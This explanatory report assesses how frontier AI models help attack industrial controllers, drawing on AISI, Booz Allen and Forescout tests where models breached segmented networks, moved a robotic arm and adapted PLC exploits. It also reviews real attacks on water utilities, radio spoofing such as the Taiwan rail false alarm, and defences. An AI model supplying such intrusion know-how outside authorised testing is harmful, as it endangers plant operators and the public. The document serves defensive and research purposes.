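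Less capable attackers may also have to wait until models like this are easy to obtain. AISI found that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro performed about as well on security tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. AISI cautions against using the five-month gap to predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jump by Mythos Preview. Still, a defence that relies on attackers not having the best models may work only for months.

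Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how experts at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to recreate attacks on a physical and digital model of a water treatment plant. They wanted to repeat the attacks after each change to the defences to see whether the change had helped. The laboratory estimates that Claude reduced the time needed to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours.

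The researchers had written many of the tools that Claude used, so the time saved measures what AI adds to a skilled team. Claude did show some independence, switching to another known method when one of the tools failed to get past a Windows security feature. The test, in summer 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic no longer counts among its leading models.

### Real controllers and machines

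The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested two advanced AI models, which it did not name, on real industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory in Virginia. The setup imitated a factory, with working controllers, operator screens, a motor drive and a robotic arm on a network divided into zones. *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), an article in the Greek trade publication InfoCom, dates the study to 6 October 2026 and calls the findings preliminary.

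The models achieved all eight objectives Booz Allen set. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrator rights, mapped the arm's protected zones and limits of movement, and moved it. In a third, a model took over the operators' display. It first changed the wrong version of the screen, but detected that this had no effect and corrected the mistake. It also found that one supervisory server had open connections to fourteen devices, including every controller the model had identified. An attacker in control of that server could have sent commands to the controllers while showing staff false readings.

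Help Net Security reports that the operators told the models only which parts of the network to test, while InfoCom says they also gave general directions. The operators supplied no source code or engineering documents. The models mostly used default passwords and the equipment's normal commands, as a skilled engineer might have done, but a single run combined work that would usually take several specialists days.

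Firewalls, segmentation and security software slowed or blocked some of the models' actions. One controller initially refused a command to stop, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. But the models often found another way, so an owner should not assume that one obstacle will stop an attacker.

This is the strongest evidence so far that models can supply both network and equipment skills. It is weaker evidence about beginners, because professionals set up the test and had to approve each exploit and each physical action. They might have caught some mistakes this way, but the approvals must also have slowed the models down, and a real attacker could approve everything.

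The test also demanded little process knowledge. Moving an arm or changing a display requires control of the equipment, but not an understanding of how to ruin a production run. One model did identify a protective relay, which trips a breaker when it detects an electrical fault, as critical to safety. That is useful general engineering knowledge, but an attacker would need to know far more to predict what would happen if the relay failed.

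Forescout, another security company, gave AI a harder technical problem. Its researchers already had an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw, for one model of PLC. They wanted Claude to adapt it to a similar PLC without the device's source code or the usual tools for watching its software run. Jones (2026) reported the results on 1 September in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*.

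Claude succeeded, but only with a lot of expert help. Forescout says a researcher had to steer it away from dead ends, correct false leads and supply technical details about the software. The final stage alone cost $535.74 in computing and took a session of 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days. Forescout acknowledges that the same researcher might have done the work faster and more cheaply without AI. Once the exploit worked, however, Claude took 12 minutes to produce two programs that ran on the controller.

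The researchers then asked Claude to turn the exploit into a tool for controlling the PLC remotely. Claude wrote to the wrong part of the PLC's memory and permanently disabled the device. This mistake would have denied an attacker lasting control, but it might have been enough for someone who only wanted to stop the machine.

Forescout's experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In AISI's 32-step test, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22, so stronger models may also need less guidance on controllers than the models in Forescout's experiment did.

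The need for expert help in attacking ordinary software has already fallen sharply. Forescout has studied whether inexperienced attackers could use AI to find and exploit new flaws, and Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* compares its results from 2025 and 2026. In 2025, 55% of the 50 models tested failed at basic flaw-finding tasks, and 93% failed to develop an exploit. In 2026, every model completed both flaw-finding tasks, and half produced a simple exploit without help. These tests covered only the technical side of breaking into a system, and the intended user, though inexperienced, already had some familiarity with the subject.

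### The process-knowledge argument

Some analysts think the main barrier to physical damage is knowing which commands would break the machinery. Help Net Security argues that attackers can easily send commands to a controller but rarely have this knowledge. It draws on a review by the security firm Kaspersky of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary phishing, ransomware and similar attacks, and Kaspersky's researchers describe many attempts to interfere with industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

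An attack on an Israeli food producer is its main example of an attacker who apparently did know. The attacker changed valve settings in a refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and also locked out the operators by changing the central controller's login details. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, partly because the replacement compressors did not match the originals. Profero, which handled the response, attributes the campaign to a group directed by the Iranian state.

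The damage fits the argument, because an attacker would learn from engineering rather than computing that liquid refrigerant can destroy a compressor. But the damage alone does not prove that the attacker planned it. As Sá and colleagues noted, interfering with an unfamiliar process has unpredictable effects, and someone opening valves at random could also have flooded the compressors. Evidence that the attacker had studied the system beforehand would strengthen the case. If the attribution is correct, the group may have had engineers to ask, so the incident is a poor guide to what an amateur could do.

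Help Net Security's example of failure is ZionSiphon, a malicious program meant to raise chlorine levels and maximise flow and pressure at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. The security firm Darktrace found that a mistake in the program's check for suitable targets made it delete itself instead of attacking. Only the part that spread the program on USB drives worked. The function for changing chlorine levels was unfinished, and the program could only partly communicate with the controllers it was supposed to attack.

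ZionSiphon is weak evidence for Help Net Security's conclusion that process knowledge explains the whole difference between the two cases. Its developers knew that too much chlorine or pressure could be harmful, but an ordinary programming error stopped the program. They also lacked the skill to communicate with the equipment. AI models have become good at correcting code and have shown that they can work with industrial equipment. ZionSiphon therefore looks more like a failure that AI could help a similar group avoid than proof of a lasting barrier.

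The broader pattern still gives the argument some support. Between September and November 2025, Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices at 14,426 internet addresses. All the attempts to change data came from one machine. Attackers who can reach a device do not necessarily try to alter the process it controls, although some may be waiting or may never have wanted to.

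### Whether models can supply process knowledge too

Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thinks this barrier is falling too. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, Thielemann argues that AI can take in technical drawings and process manuals from public sources, so politically motivated hackers or anyone else determined enough can learn how a control loop works. Kaspersky says industrial firms are putting their engineering problems into public models, and it expects attackers eventually to benefit from the knowledge that builds up there.

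Help Net Security describes Monterrey as the start of this change, because Claude explained the importance of an industrial gateway to an attacker who had not been looking for one. That help was valuable, but it was limited to knowledge of equipment. An attacker can recognise a gateway without knowing which pumps are behind it or what would happen if one stopped.

The reply is more convincing for general engineering than for a particular plant. A textbook can explain why liquid damages a compressor, and a model can explain it to someone who would never have opened the textbook. To use that fact, the attacker must also know which setting controls which valve and whether a safety device would intervene. Those details are usually in the plant's files or its staff's memory, and a model cannot supply them unless it has had access to those files.

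The FBI found that the group using manufacturers' configuration software had copied project files, which hold a controller's program and settings, from some of its victims. A model might help an outsider interpret them. That would make project files worth protecting even if they contain no passwords, and it would weaken any defence that relies on the plant being too unusual for strangers to understand. But none of the tests described here required a model to predict, from a plant's own documents, which change would cause serious damage, so both sides of the argument are still partly guessing.

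Process knowledge also matters less when the attacker has no particular result in mind, and a beginner with a capable model may cause damage without being able to choose what kind. Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack may disrupt them. Claude disabled Forescout's controller by accident, and simple lockouts disrupted American water utilities.

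## Protecting industrial controllers

The attackers who disrupted American water utilities in 2026 connected to the controllers much as an engineer would, because the controllers were on the public internet and required little or no authentication.

### Why simple attacks work

In April 2026 the security firm Censys found more than 5,200 controllers from one manufacturer on the internet, about three-quarters of them in the United States (Jacobs, *Iran-linked hackers are now targeting industrial controllers in US infrastructure*). Many controllers are online for convenience. Of those attacked in July, many were connected to a cellular modem with no firewall or gateway in between (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Warns Water Utilities*). Unless restricted, such a modem gives strangers the same access as the owner's staff.

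Owners could keep many of those strangers out by setting a password. *IRGC Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), a government advisory, reports that the controllers an Iranian group took over in 2023 were on the internet with their default passwords. The FBI and EPA found that in some of the July 2026 lockouts, attackers had turned on password protection that had been off.

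A third weakness is that older protocols don't check who sent a command. Modbus, for example, dates from 1979 and is still common in plants. A Modbus request contains a device number, an action such as reading or writing a value, and the data. It can include a checksum to catch transmission errors, but it has no field that proves who sent it, so the controller carries out any correctly formatted request. That was reasonable when sending a request meant plugging in a cable inside the plant. Some protocols now have secure versions that check the sender, but both ends must support them, and plants keep controllers for decades.

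### What the attacks achieved

Most attacks by pro-Russia hacktivists have been a nuisance. The December 2025 advisory from the FBI and its partners describes four main groups. Once they get into an operator screen, they change set points and limits, clear alarms, change the login details and film the results for social media. The most common effect is a temporary loss of view, when staff can't see the process on their screens and have to manage it by hand. Even that can be expensive, because the owner may need to hire a programmer to restore the controller.

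The groups regularly exaggerate. They often research a victim only after breaking in, and sometimes name the wrong company. When they claim to have switched off a screen, the operators may have switched it off themselves while responding to the attack. The agencies judge that these hackers often misunderstand the processes they interfere with and can't predict the effects. The hackers have still caused some physical damage and attacked occupied factories, although the agencies knew of no injuries.

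False readings are more dangerous, because staff may not know they need to act. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), written with six other agencies, describes attackers who altered the data on operators' displays and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a process could become unsafe without warning. At one site, the attackers loaded a program that kept the equipment working but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. Getting in took little skill, but rewriting the program took more, because the attackers had to understand it well enough to remove the protection and leave the rest running. The agencies report disruption and financial loss in a few cases, but no injuries or explosions.

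The evidence of such tampering is weaker for petrol stations, where automatic gauges measure the fuel in underground tanks. CPO Magazine's *CISA*, an article on the July attacks, links disabled shutdowns and alarms to earlier attacks on these gauges. The FBI and its partners describe the same effects in PLCs but don't mention tank gauges. A false fuel level could hide a leak or an overfilled tank, but this has not been reported.

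Several attacks have had clear physical effects. In January 2024, hackers used a remote login system to reach the controls of a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, a town of about 5,000 people. The tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes, until staff took the system offline and switched to manual control, according to *Russia-linked hacking group suspected of carrying out cyberattack on Texas water facility* (Lyngaas, 2024). In July 2026, attackers shut down the controls in Braham, Minnesota, which stopped the town's well and treatment plant. Its 1,700 residents temporarily had only the water already in the tower, and the city asked them to use less for a few hours, according to *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Attacks on refrigeration systems have spoiled food in grocery stores on US military bases and across Europe, according to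 *The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties* (NPR, 2026).

Braham was unusual among the Minnesota towns. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain lost some automation or communications but kept the water running by hand. The number of affected places is therefore a poor measure of harm. By early August at least 12 states had reported attacks, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*, but Minnesota officials stressed that malicious activity in a system did not always interrupt the water supply.

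### How firm the attributions are

Two separate sets of attacks hit US controllers in 2026, and the evidence about who carried them out differs between them. The FBI and its partners publicly blame an Iranian-affiliated group for the campaign that began by March. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, go further and identify the group as CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies had tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards after the 2023 attacks. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises Unit 42's findings.

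No one has yet formally attributed the wave of attacks on water systems that began on 27 July, but officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that US intelligence agencies consider Iran the likely culprit in Minnesota. The security company LevelBlue (2026) says the two campaigns share technical features but may not be the same operation. The typical July attack was also cruder, because it locked owners out instead of rewriting their programs, though at least one victim found altered program files.

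| Attacks | Who is thought responsible | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75 US devices, from November 2023 | CyberAv3ngers, for Iran | Firm: public finding by US agencies |
| Muleshoe, January 2024 | Russian-speaking hackers | Weak on state involvement: the security firm Mandiant linked the channel that claimed the attack to Russian military intelligence, but could not say who carried it out |
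| Hacktivist attacks on operator screens | Four pro-Russia groups | Firm on the groups as a whole, less so on single attacks, given their false claims |
| PLC campaign since March 2026 | Iranian-affiliated group | Firm on the Iranian link: public finding by US agencies |
| Water systems, from 27 July 2026 | Iran suspected | Tentative: officials speaking to the press |
| Refrigeration systems, 2026 | Iran suspected | Tentative: experts and officials speaking to NPR |

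The hacktivist groups also vary in their links to the Russian state. The FBI and its partners assess that a Kremlin-backed youth-monitoring centre created one of them, NoName057(16), as a covert project. Military intelligence probably supported the founding of another, Cyber Army of Russia Reborn. That group's administrators later grew unhappy with the funding and helped form a third group, Z-Pentest, without military intelligence support. The fourth, Sector16, is a novice group that may have had indirect state help. An attack by any of them could therefore come from an amateur, a government employee or someone in between.

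### Listing every controller and connection

The same defences work against all of these groups, so an owner doesn't need to know who is attacking. The first is an inventory of every controller, the software version it runs, the computers that can program it and every route by which a message can reach it. Without one, the owner may secure the main plant and miss a pump station on the edge of town.

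Inventories most often miss connections that somebody else installed. For example, a contractor might fit a modem to monitor a tank and leave it running after the contract ends. The modem's traffic bypasses the plant's firewall. The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn that owners who rely on outside firms may not realise their systems are exposed, and CISA advises even well-run utilities to check their external connections for this reason.

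An owner can check the list against other evidence. Someone should visit each site, open the cabinets and trace the cables. Mobile phone bills may reveal a forgotten modem, and each contractor should confirm in writing which connections it has installed or can still use. The owner should also search the internet for its own equipment, as the FBI and its partners recommend. The search should extend beyond the utility's internet addresses, because a cellular modem usually has an address that belongs to the phone company.

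If the search finds an exposed device with a weak or default password, owners should assume that someone has already broken in, according to the FBI's hacktivist advisory. They should isolate and investigate the device before securing it, or they may leave an intruder's changes in place.

### Taking controllers off the internet

The next step is to make sure no controller accepts connections directly from the internet. This comes before passwords and patches because it protects even controllers that have neither, and it keeps attackers from reaching weak protocols. Staff who need remote access should connect to a gateway, which checks who they are and then makes a separate connection to the equipment. For remote sites, the FBI and EPA suggest a private mobile network, which keeps the modems off the public internet.

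The owner can verify the change by checking from an outside connection, such as a home line, that the controller no longer responds at its old address. A contractor may later reconnect the device to fix a fault, so the owner should repeat the test on a schedule and after every maintenance visit. Contractors also need to know about the change in advance. The FBI and its partners note that some contractors rely on an internet connection to monitor equipment and may not know about the attacks.

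Attackers can also break in through the gateway itself. According to NPR, US officials believe that hackers compromised up to 50 commercial ships through known flaws in a common brand of device that manages firewalls and remote access. In some cases, the hackers then moved from the ship's office network to the one that controls physical equipment. An official said the hackers could have affected steering and propulsion but gave no example of this happening. A gateway that is kept updated is still safer than an exposed controller.

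### Passwords and remote logins

Every controller, operator screen and modem needs its own password. Hacktivists collect lists of known default passwords, and if a contractor uses one password for all its customers, an attacker who learns it can access all of their systems. Setting a password also prevents an intruder from setting one first and locking out the owner.

For remote access, the owner should also require multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Most of these controllers can't do this, but the FBI and its partners explain that the gateway in front of them can. The gateway can also block repeated password guesses. The failed logins at Monterrey suggest that good passwords still matter.

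To check this step, an engineer can try the factory password on each device during a planned outage and confirm that it fails. The owner should also log in from outside to confirm that the gateway requires the second proof, then review the account list and remove the accounts of anyone who has left. Shared accounts are a common weakness in this defence. If five technicians use one login, nobody can tell which of them changed a setting, and people put off changing the password when one leaves because it is inconvenient.

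### Dividing the network

Segmentation limits what an intruder can reach from the office network, where staff open emails and browse the web. The usual design puts a buffer network between the office and plant networks. Office computers can collect data from a server in the buffer but cannot contact a controller. The firewalls on either side of the buffer should block everything by default and allow only connections that someone has listed and justified.

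A one-way gateway is stricter because its hardware can send data in only one direction. For example, one side may have a light transmitter and the other only a receiver. Managers can see pump readings at their desks, but no command can travel back along the same path, even if an attacker controls every computer in the office. The NSA and its partners recommend these gateways, where appropriate, for sending readings to the databases that store a plant's history. One-way gateways don't suit connections that engineers need for remote repairs.

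Segmentation tends to weaken. Someone adds a temporary firewall rule during an emergency and forgets it, or connects a laptop to both the office and control networks. A server that many devices trust can also undo the separation, like the supervisory server linked to fourteen devices in Booz Allen's laboratory. Network diagrams won't reveal these problems, so the owner should check from an office computer that controllers do not respond, and ask for a current reason for every firewall rule. Rules that allow only certain addresses won't block an attacker who takes over an approved engineer's computer.

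### Locking the controller's program

Write protection blocks changes to a controller's program, which matters if an intruder gets past the earlier defences. Some controllers have a software setting for this, and others have a physical switch. When the switch is in the "run" position, the controller keeps running but rejects new programs sent over the network. A remote attacker can't turn the switch, so it is one of the strongest protections for the effort.

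An engineer must check the program before turning the switch, because the switch will protect a malicious program just as well as a legitimate one. The FBI and its partners report that malicious programs from the 2023 attacks were still turning up in 2026. Engineers should compare the running program with a copy stored offline, and check that copy too in case someone made it after the break-in. They also need to look inside reusable blocks of code. The attackers in the 2026 campaign changed some of these blocks, so an engineer who only looked quickly at the main program could have missed the change.

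The lock often fails because somebody leaves it open. For example, a contractor who updates programs remotely may ask the owner to keep the switch in the remote position. Staff can check the switch on their normal rounds, and during an outage an engineer can try to load a harmless program to confirm that the controller rejects it. Locking the program does not lock the set points, because operators have to change them during normal work. An intruder at an operator's screen may therefore still be able to raise a pressure or stop a pump. Preventing damage then depends on limits that no network command can change, and on staff who can run the plant manually.

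### Patching

Government advice differs on how early to patch. The NSA and its partners list patching second for Siemens controllers, after the inventory. The FBI's advisory on the Iranian campaign lists disconnection and write protection among the immediate steps and patching among the follow-ups. Patching later makes more sense for most controllers. The attackers in that campaign relied on exposed and poorly configured controllers rather than a newly discovered flaw, and an update does not add authentication to a protocol that lacks it. Patching a controller can also require an outage, while disconnecting a modem may take minutes.

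Devices at the edge of the network are an exception, as the ships show. Gateways, firewalls and modems have to connect directly to the internet, so their owners should install security updates without waiting for the next maintenance period. The same applies to a controller if attackers are already exploiting a flaw in it and the owner can't isolate it.

Engineers should test updates on spare equipment first, since a faulty update can stop a process as effectively as an attack. After installing an update, they should read the version number from the device itself, because a work order marked "complete" may cover only the controllers that the technician could reach. Some older controllers no longer get updates. The FBI and EPA recommend setting a date to replace these and strictly isolating them until then. They also recommend forecasting which devices will lose support in the next 12 months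 and reviewing that forecast every quarter.

### Watching for commands at the wrong time

Traffic on industrial networks is repetitive, which makes some attacks easy to notice. The same few computers read the same data from the same controllers all day, and engineers change programs only occasionally. The NSA and its partners therefore advise owners to record normal traffic and raise an alert when a command to write data arrives outside a maintenance window, comes from an unfamiliar computer, or has no matching work order. This works even if the attacker uses legitimate engineering software, which antivirus programs are not designed to block.

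Even one unexpected change to a controller's program is a better warning sign than a large number of probes, and attackers can more easily avoid alerts based on traffic volume. Unit 42 found that on one day in November 2025 the Iranian group sent 4,423 probes from nine addresses to 16 organisations, in a random pattern that kept it below the usual thresholds for detecting a scan. Blocking traffic from foreign countries helps only a little, because the group rented servers from ordinary European hosting companies, and other attackers could rent them in the victim's own country.

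The owner can test the alarm by having an engineer make a harmless change at an unscheduled time without telling the staff on watch. The test also measures how long a person takes to respond, which matters because at a small utility the alert may go to an inbox that nobody reads until morning, and a tank could overflow in the meantime. Monitoring can also miss an attacker who waits for a real maintenance window, so engineers should compare the controller's program before and after each maintenance visit. If someone may have falsified the displays, staff need to check a gauge on the equipment itself.

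### When the plant uses AI

These defences mostly detect people or computers that shouldn't be giving commands. But a learned model that controls equipment can send a harmful command with full permission. If an attacker falsifies a meter reading, for example, the model may respond with the wrong dose. Neither write protection nor the monitoring described above would catch this, because the command comes from the usual computer at the usual time and the controller's program hasn't changed.

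At Hwaseong, for example, a falsely high cloudiness reading could make the dosing model misclassify the water and add too much coagulant. The system's later corrections would help only if the attacker had left the other readings alone. The effect could outlast the attack if engineers retrain the model on data that includes the false readings.

The effect of a falsified meter reading depends on where the attacker changes it. Changing only the figure on an operator's screen would mislead the operator but wouldn't affect a model that gets its data directly from the meter. Staff could even discover the deception by noticing that the model's response doesn't match the screen. Changing the reading before it reaches either the screen or the model would give both the operator and the model false data.

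When a model only advises, the operator can refuse its suggestions. This is a useful safeguard if the operator has another way to judge the water, such as a laboratory sample, and still knows how to choose a dose. Approval adds little protection if the operator sees only the same false reading as the model, or has approved hundreds of good suggestions in a row. An advisory model is also easier to isolate. A one-way gateway can send plant data to a model on another network, and the operator can enter the chosen setting by hand. A model outside the plant that adjusts equipment itself needs a connection back into it, which the owner has to defend.

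The December 2025 guidance on AI in OT from CISA and its partners sets out four principles. Owners should understand the risks of AI and train staff in them, use AI only where there is a good reason to, set up governance and continuous testing, and keep human oversight and a way to fail safely. The guidance favours pushing data out of the plant over giving an AI system standing access to the plant. It also says that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.

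The guidance leaves engineers to turn these principles into settings. One useful measure is to have the controller limit how far and how fast the model can change a value. Suppose the correct dose is 20 milligrams per litre and a false reading causes the model to output 40. If the controller allows a change of only 2 milligrams per litre each hour, the dose will be 26 after three hours, which gives staff time to take a sample. But the limit also slows the response to a real storm, when a fast change may be necessary. A second meter can help, especially if it uses a separate connection. The controller could allow a rapid change when the two readings agree, and return to a fixed rule or a human decision when they don't.

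The model's account should have permission to change only the settings it needs, and should not be able to load a new program. Engineers can test the setup by replaying old data to an offline copy of the system with one sensor's readings falsified, first suddenly and then by a little more each day. The gradual change is harder to detect because each reading looks plausible next to the previous one.

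## Protecting radio commands and satellite positioning

Taking a controller off the internet does not protect it from someone nearby with a transmitter. Trains, drones and remote pumping stations often take commands by radio, and a receiver picks up any signal on its channel that is strong enough and in the right format. If the receiver cannot check who sent a message, as is the case for a controller that uses Modbus, it will act on a stranger's command as it would on its owner's.

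### Encryption, authentication and replay

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. Encryption alone doesn't keep strangers from sending messages, though owners often assume it does. Many radio systems encrypt by combining each bit of the message, m, with a bit of a secret sequence, k, to give the transmitted signal c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ flips a bit of m wherever k contains a 1. If an attacker flips one bit of c, the same bit flips in the decrypted message. An attacker who knows the layout of the messages could therefore change a value without being able to read it.

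Authentication lets a receiver detect forged and altered messages. The sender adds a message authentication code, a short tag computed from the message and a secret key. The receiver computes the tag again and rejects the message if the two differ. Without the key, an attacker can't make a valid tag for a new command, but can record a genuine command with its tag and resend it later. To prevent this, the sender includes a counter or the time in the data that the tag covers, and the receiver rejects any message that isn't newer than the last one. Carmakers also use such tags for messages between the computers inside a vehicle.

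| Protection | Stops eavesdropping | Stops forged or altered messages | Stops replayed messages | Stops jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption alone | Yes | Not reliably | No | No |
| Authentication tag alone | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tag that covers a counter or the time | No | Yes | Yes | No |

TETRA, a European radio standard common in policing, transport and utilities, shows why the differences matter. *All cops are broadcasting*, by Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, was the first detailed public analysis of its security, which had relied on secret cryptography. The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) describes the same researchers' later findings. TETRA has no message authentication, and handsets accept unencrypted messages even on an encrypted network. Encryption therefore protects genuine messages from eavesdroppers but does not stop attackers from sending false ones to the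 handsets. Text messages with additional end-to-end encryption also had no replay protection.

Midnight Blue also demonstrated the problem in an industrial setting by inserting false control messages of the kind that utilities send to remote equipment, according to Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities*. As of August 2025, the researchers knew of no real attacks using these flaws, and no patch existed for the missing authentication. They advised owners who send data over TETRA to add a connection on top of it that has its own encryption and authentication, such as a virtual private network. This works between two computers, but it doesn't protect voice calls or the alarm button on a handset.

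### The false alarm on Taiwan's high-speed railway

Late on 5 April 2026, a 23-year-old university student surnamed Lin allegedly sent a false emergency alarm over the TETRA network of Taiwan's high-speed railway. Prosecutors indicted Lin on 7 October. The indictment followed nearly six months of investigation and settles several points on which earlier reports differ, though it is still an accusation and not a court's finding.

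*高鐵通訊系統遭入侵釀列車急煞 檢方起訴男大生求刑2年* (吳, 2026) reports that, according to the indictment, a friend surnamed Chen had supplied a handset and the network's settings. Lin joined the network at Taoyuan station at 10:27 pm, then sent the alarm at 11:23 pm from a bus near Taichung station. The control centre's system automatically passed the alarm to nearby trains, and four drivers braked by hand. Three of the trains were in passenger service and the fourth was empty.

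Sources give different numbers of trains, probably because one train was empty. The railway's statement, as reported in Shan's *Student who allegedly disrupted rail network on bail* (2026), mentioned three operating trains. The indictment and Focus Taiwan's *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains* (2026) both give four.

Only the relay of the alarm was automatic. A standing rule requires any driver who receives an alarm to stop the train by hand, according to UDN's *無線電遭盜接…立委：系統19年未換 7道驗證失效*, so stopping the trains required no decision from the control room. Accounts of the braking also vary. heise online's *Student stopped Taiwanese high-speed trains after hacking into radio system* describes the trains as stopping automatically, while Taipei Times says the control centre alerted them under its procedures.

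The alarm delayed four trains by an average of 12 minutes each, or 48 minutes in total. The Next Web reported that total as a 48-minute disruption of the entire network. Normal service resumed at 11:43 pm, 20 minutes after the alarm, once staff had inspected the line and found nothing wrong.

UDN's *高鐵無線電遭盜接…立委曝系統19年未換7道驗證無效 交通部出手了* reports that when staff radioed the sender back, the person claimed to be at the Zuoying depot in the south and to have pressed the button by accident with the radio in a pocket. But the alarm had come from the Taichung section, in the middle of the line. The real handset with that identity was in a locker at a third place, the Liujia depot, and the employee who carried it was on leave. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) adds that the logs linked the alarm to a radio that nobody had been assigned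 to use that day. Since that radio wasn't missing, someone had probably copied its identity. The company went to the police the next day. According to heise online, they used the network's logs to locate the signals and surveillance cameras to identify Lin.

These checks compared an identity, a location and a duty roster, all of which the company already had, and required no cryptography. The company could in principle have made the same comparison at 10:27 pm, when a handset that should have been in a locker joined the network. An automatic alert then would have given staff 56 minutes to investigate before the alarm.

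Prosecutors blame a system that could not verify whether a user was authorised, according to UDN's *高鐵無線電系統遭入侵釀多班列車急煞 2駭客遭訴主嫌男大生求刑2年*. Politicians and the press emphasised that Lin had defeated seven verification steps, but these include switching on the handset, unlocking it and sending the signal. The steps help if a stranger picks up a genuine handset but do little against a copy, because the network cannot check whether anyone completed them.

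How much skill the attack took is less clear. According to early reports, including one in Taipei Times, Lin recorded the railway's signals and worked out the settings from them. According to the indictment, Chen supplied the full settings, which Chen claims to have got from someone online. Crystal Tu, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Domino Theory that the breach seemed to come from leaked settings and poor control of devices rather than broken cryptography. If so, someone else had already done the hardest part, and the attack would score much lower for expertise than the early reports suggest. Prosecutors attribute the attack to curiosity about radio and want a two-year sentence for Lin. They found no evidence that Chen knew about the plan to send an alarm.

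Taipei Times reports that Lin could also get onto the radio channels of a city fire department and an airport metro line.

### Changing keys and checking identities

It is unclear when the railway's radio parameters were last changed. Many reports say they had not changed in 19 years, a claim that seems to have started with Lee Kun-tse, a legislator who pointed out that the system dated from 2007 and asked whether anyone had updated its passwords. Kaspersky ICS CERT writes only that the parameters had "apparently" stayed the same. The head of Taiwan's Railway Bureau replied that the company dealt with its equipment and passwords regularly. Motorola Solutions (2020) had also announced an upgrade of the radio system about five and a half years before the attack, but the upgrade may not have changed the keys, since operators sometimes load the old settings into new equipment to avoid reprogramming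 every handset.

Changing keys regularly, known as key rotation, limits how long a leaked copy is useful. If a railway changes its keys every three months, a copy works for three months at most. An owner should also change keys whenever a handset disappears or someone with access to the keys leaves. A separate key for each handset makes this much easier, because the owner can cancel one without recalling the rest.

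Key rotation can also fail if a weak system shares a key with a stronger one. Midnight Blue found that TETRA networks supporting several encryption methods use the same network key for all of them. An attacker who recovers the key through the weakest method can read or forge traffic that uses the stronger ones. Midnight Blue recommends switching off the weak method and then replacing every key, since the old ones may already have leaked.

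UDN's *無線電盜接案 高鐵增設監控巡檢機制、系統身分加密驗證* reports that, since the attack, Taiwan's railway has recalled every handset, replaced the identity numbers with random ones and added encryption to make the settings harder to read out. Random numbers are harder to guess, but an identity number is more like a user name than a password, and anyone who obtains it can still copy it.

The company also added an alert for an identity that registers in two places within a short time. This would catch a copy if the genuine handset were in use elsewhere. It might not have caught Lin, because the genuine handset was in a locker and may have been switched off. The copy registered in Taoyuan and later appeared near Taichung, but a real employee could make that journey by train in an hour.

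The most important change is an encrypted identity check, which the company said it was adding to the existing system. Such checks usually use challenge and response, in which the network sends the handset a random number, and the handset combines it with a secret key and returns the result. The key is never transmitted, and a recorded answer is useless because the next challenge will be different. This should stop an attacker who has only the network's settings and an identity number. However, the check doesn't verify the messages sent after the handset joins the network. Midnight Blue inserted false messages into TETRA networks even with that kind of authentication turned on, so the railway will still need its monitoring.

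### Poland and the difference between stopping and steering

Poland had a similar attack in August 2023, when someone sent false stop signals by radio to trains near the city of Szczecin. *The Cheap Radio Hack That Disrupted Poland's Railway System* (Greenberg, 2023) reported that more than 20 trains stopped. The attackers mixed the signals with the Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin, but police soon arrested two Polish citizens over radio interference with trains. The railway used an old analogue system with no encryption or authentication, so the attack was simpler than the one in Taiwan, where the sender needed the settings of a particular network. Unlike in Taiwan, equipment on Polish trains applies the brakes automatically when it receives the signal.

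Both railways made it easy to stop a train because a real alarm may mean that someone is on the track, and a driver who waited for proof could kill them. It therefore makes sense to stop first and verify the alarm before restarting, although a sudden stop can also cause harm.

That reasoning doesn't extend to commands that move something. Kaspersky ICS CERT compares the Taiwan case to a 2008 attack in Łódź, Poland. A schoolboy there used a home-made transmitter to switch the points under moving trams, derailing them and hurting a dozen people. A tram operator loses little by having the points reject a command that lacks a valid tag, because the driver can stop and call for help. One expert quoted by Domino Theory worries that a forged message could one day give trains a fatal instruction. The Taiwan alarm only signalled drivers to stop, and nothing reported about it suggests that it could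 have given such an instruction.

### Authenticating a drone's command link

Often no person checks a drone's commands before it carries them out, so the radio link has to reject unauthorized ones. Many civilian drones exchange commands and status messages with the ground using MAVLink, an open protocol. The first version of MAVLink could not verify who sent a message, but the second can if the owner turns on message signing.

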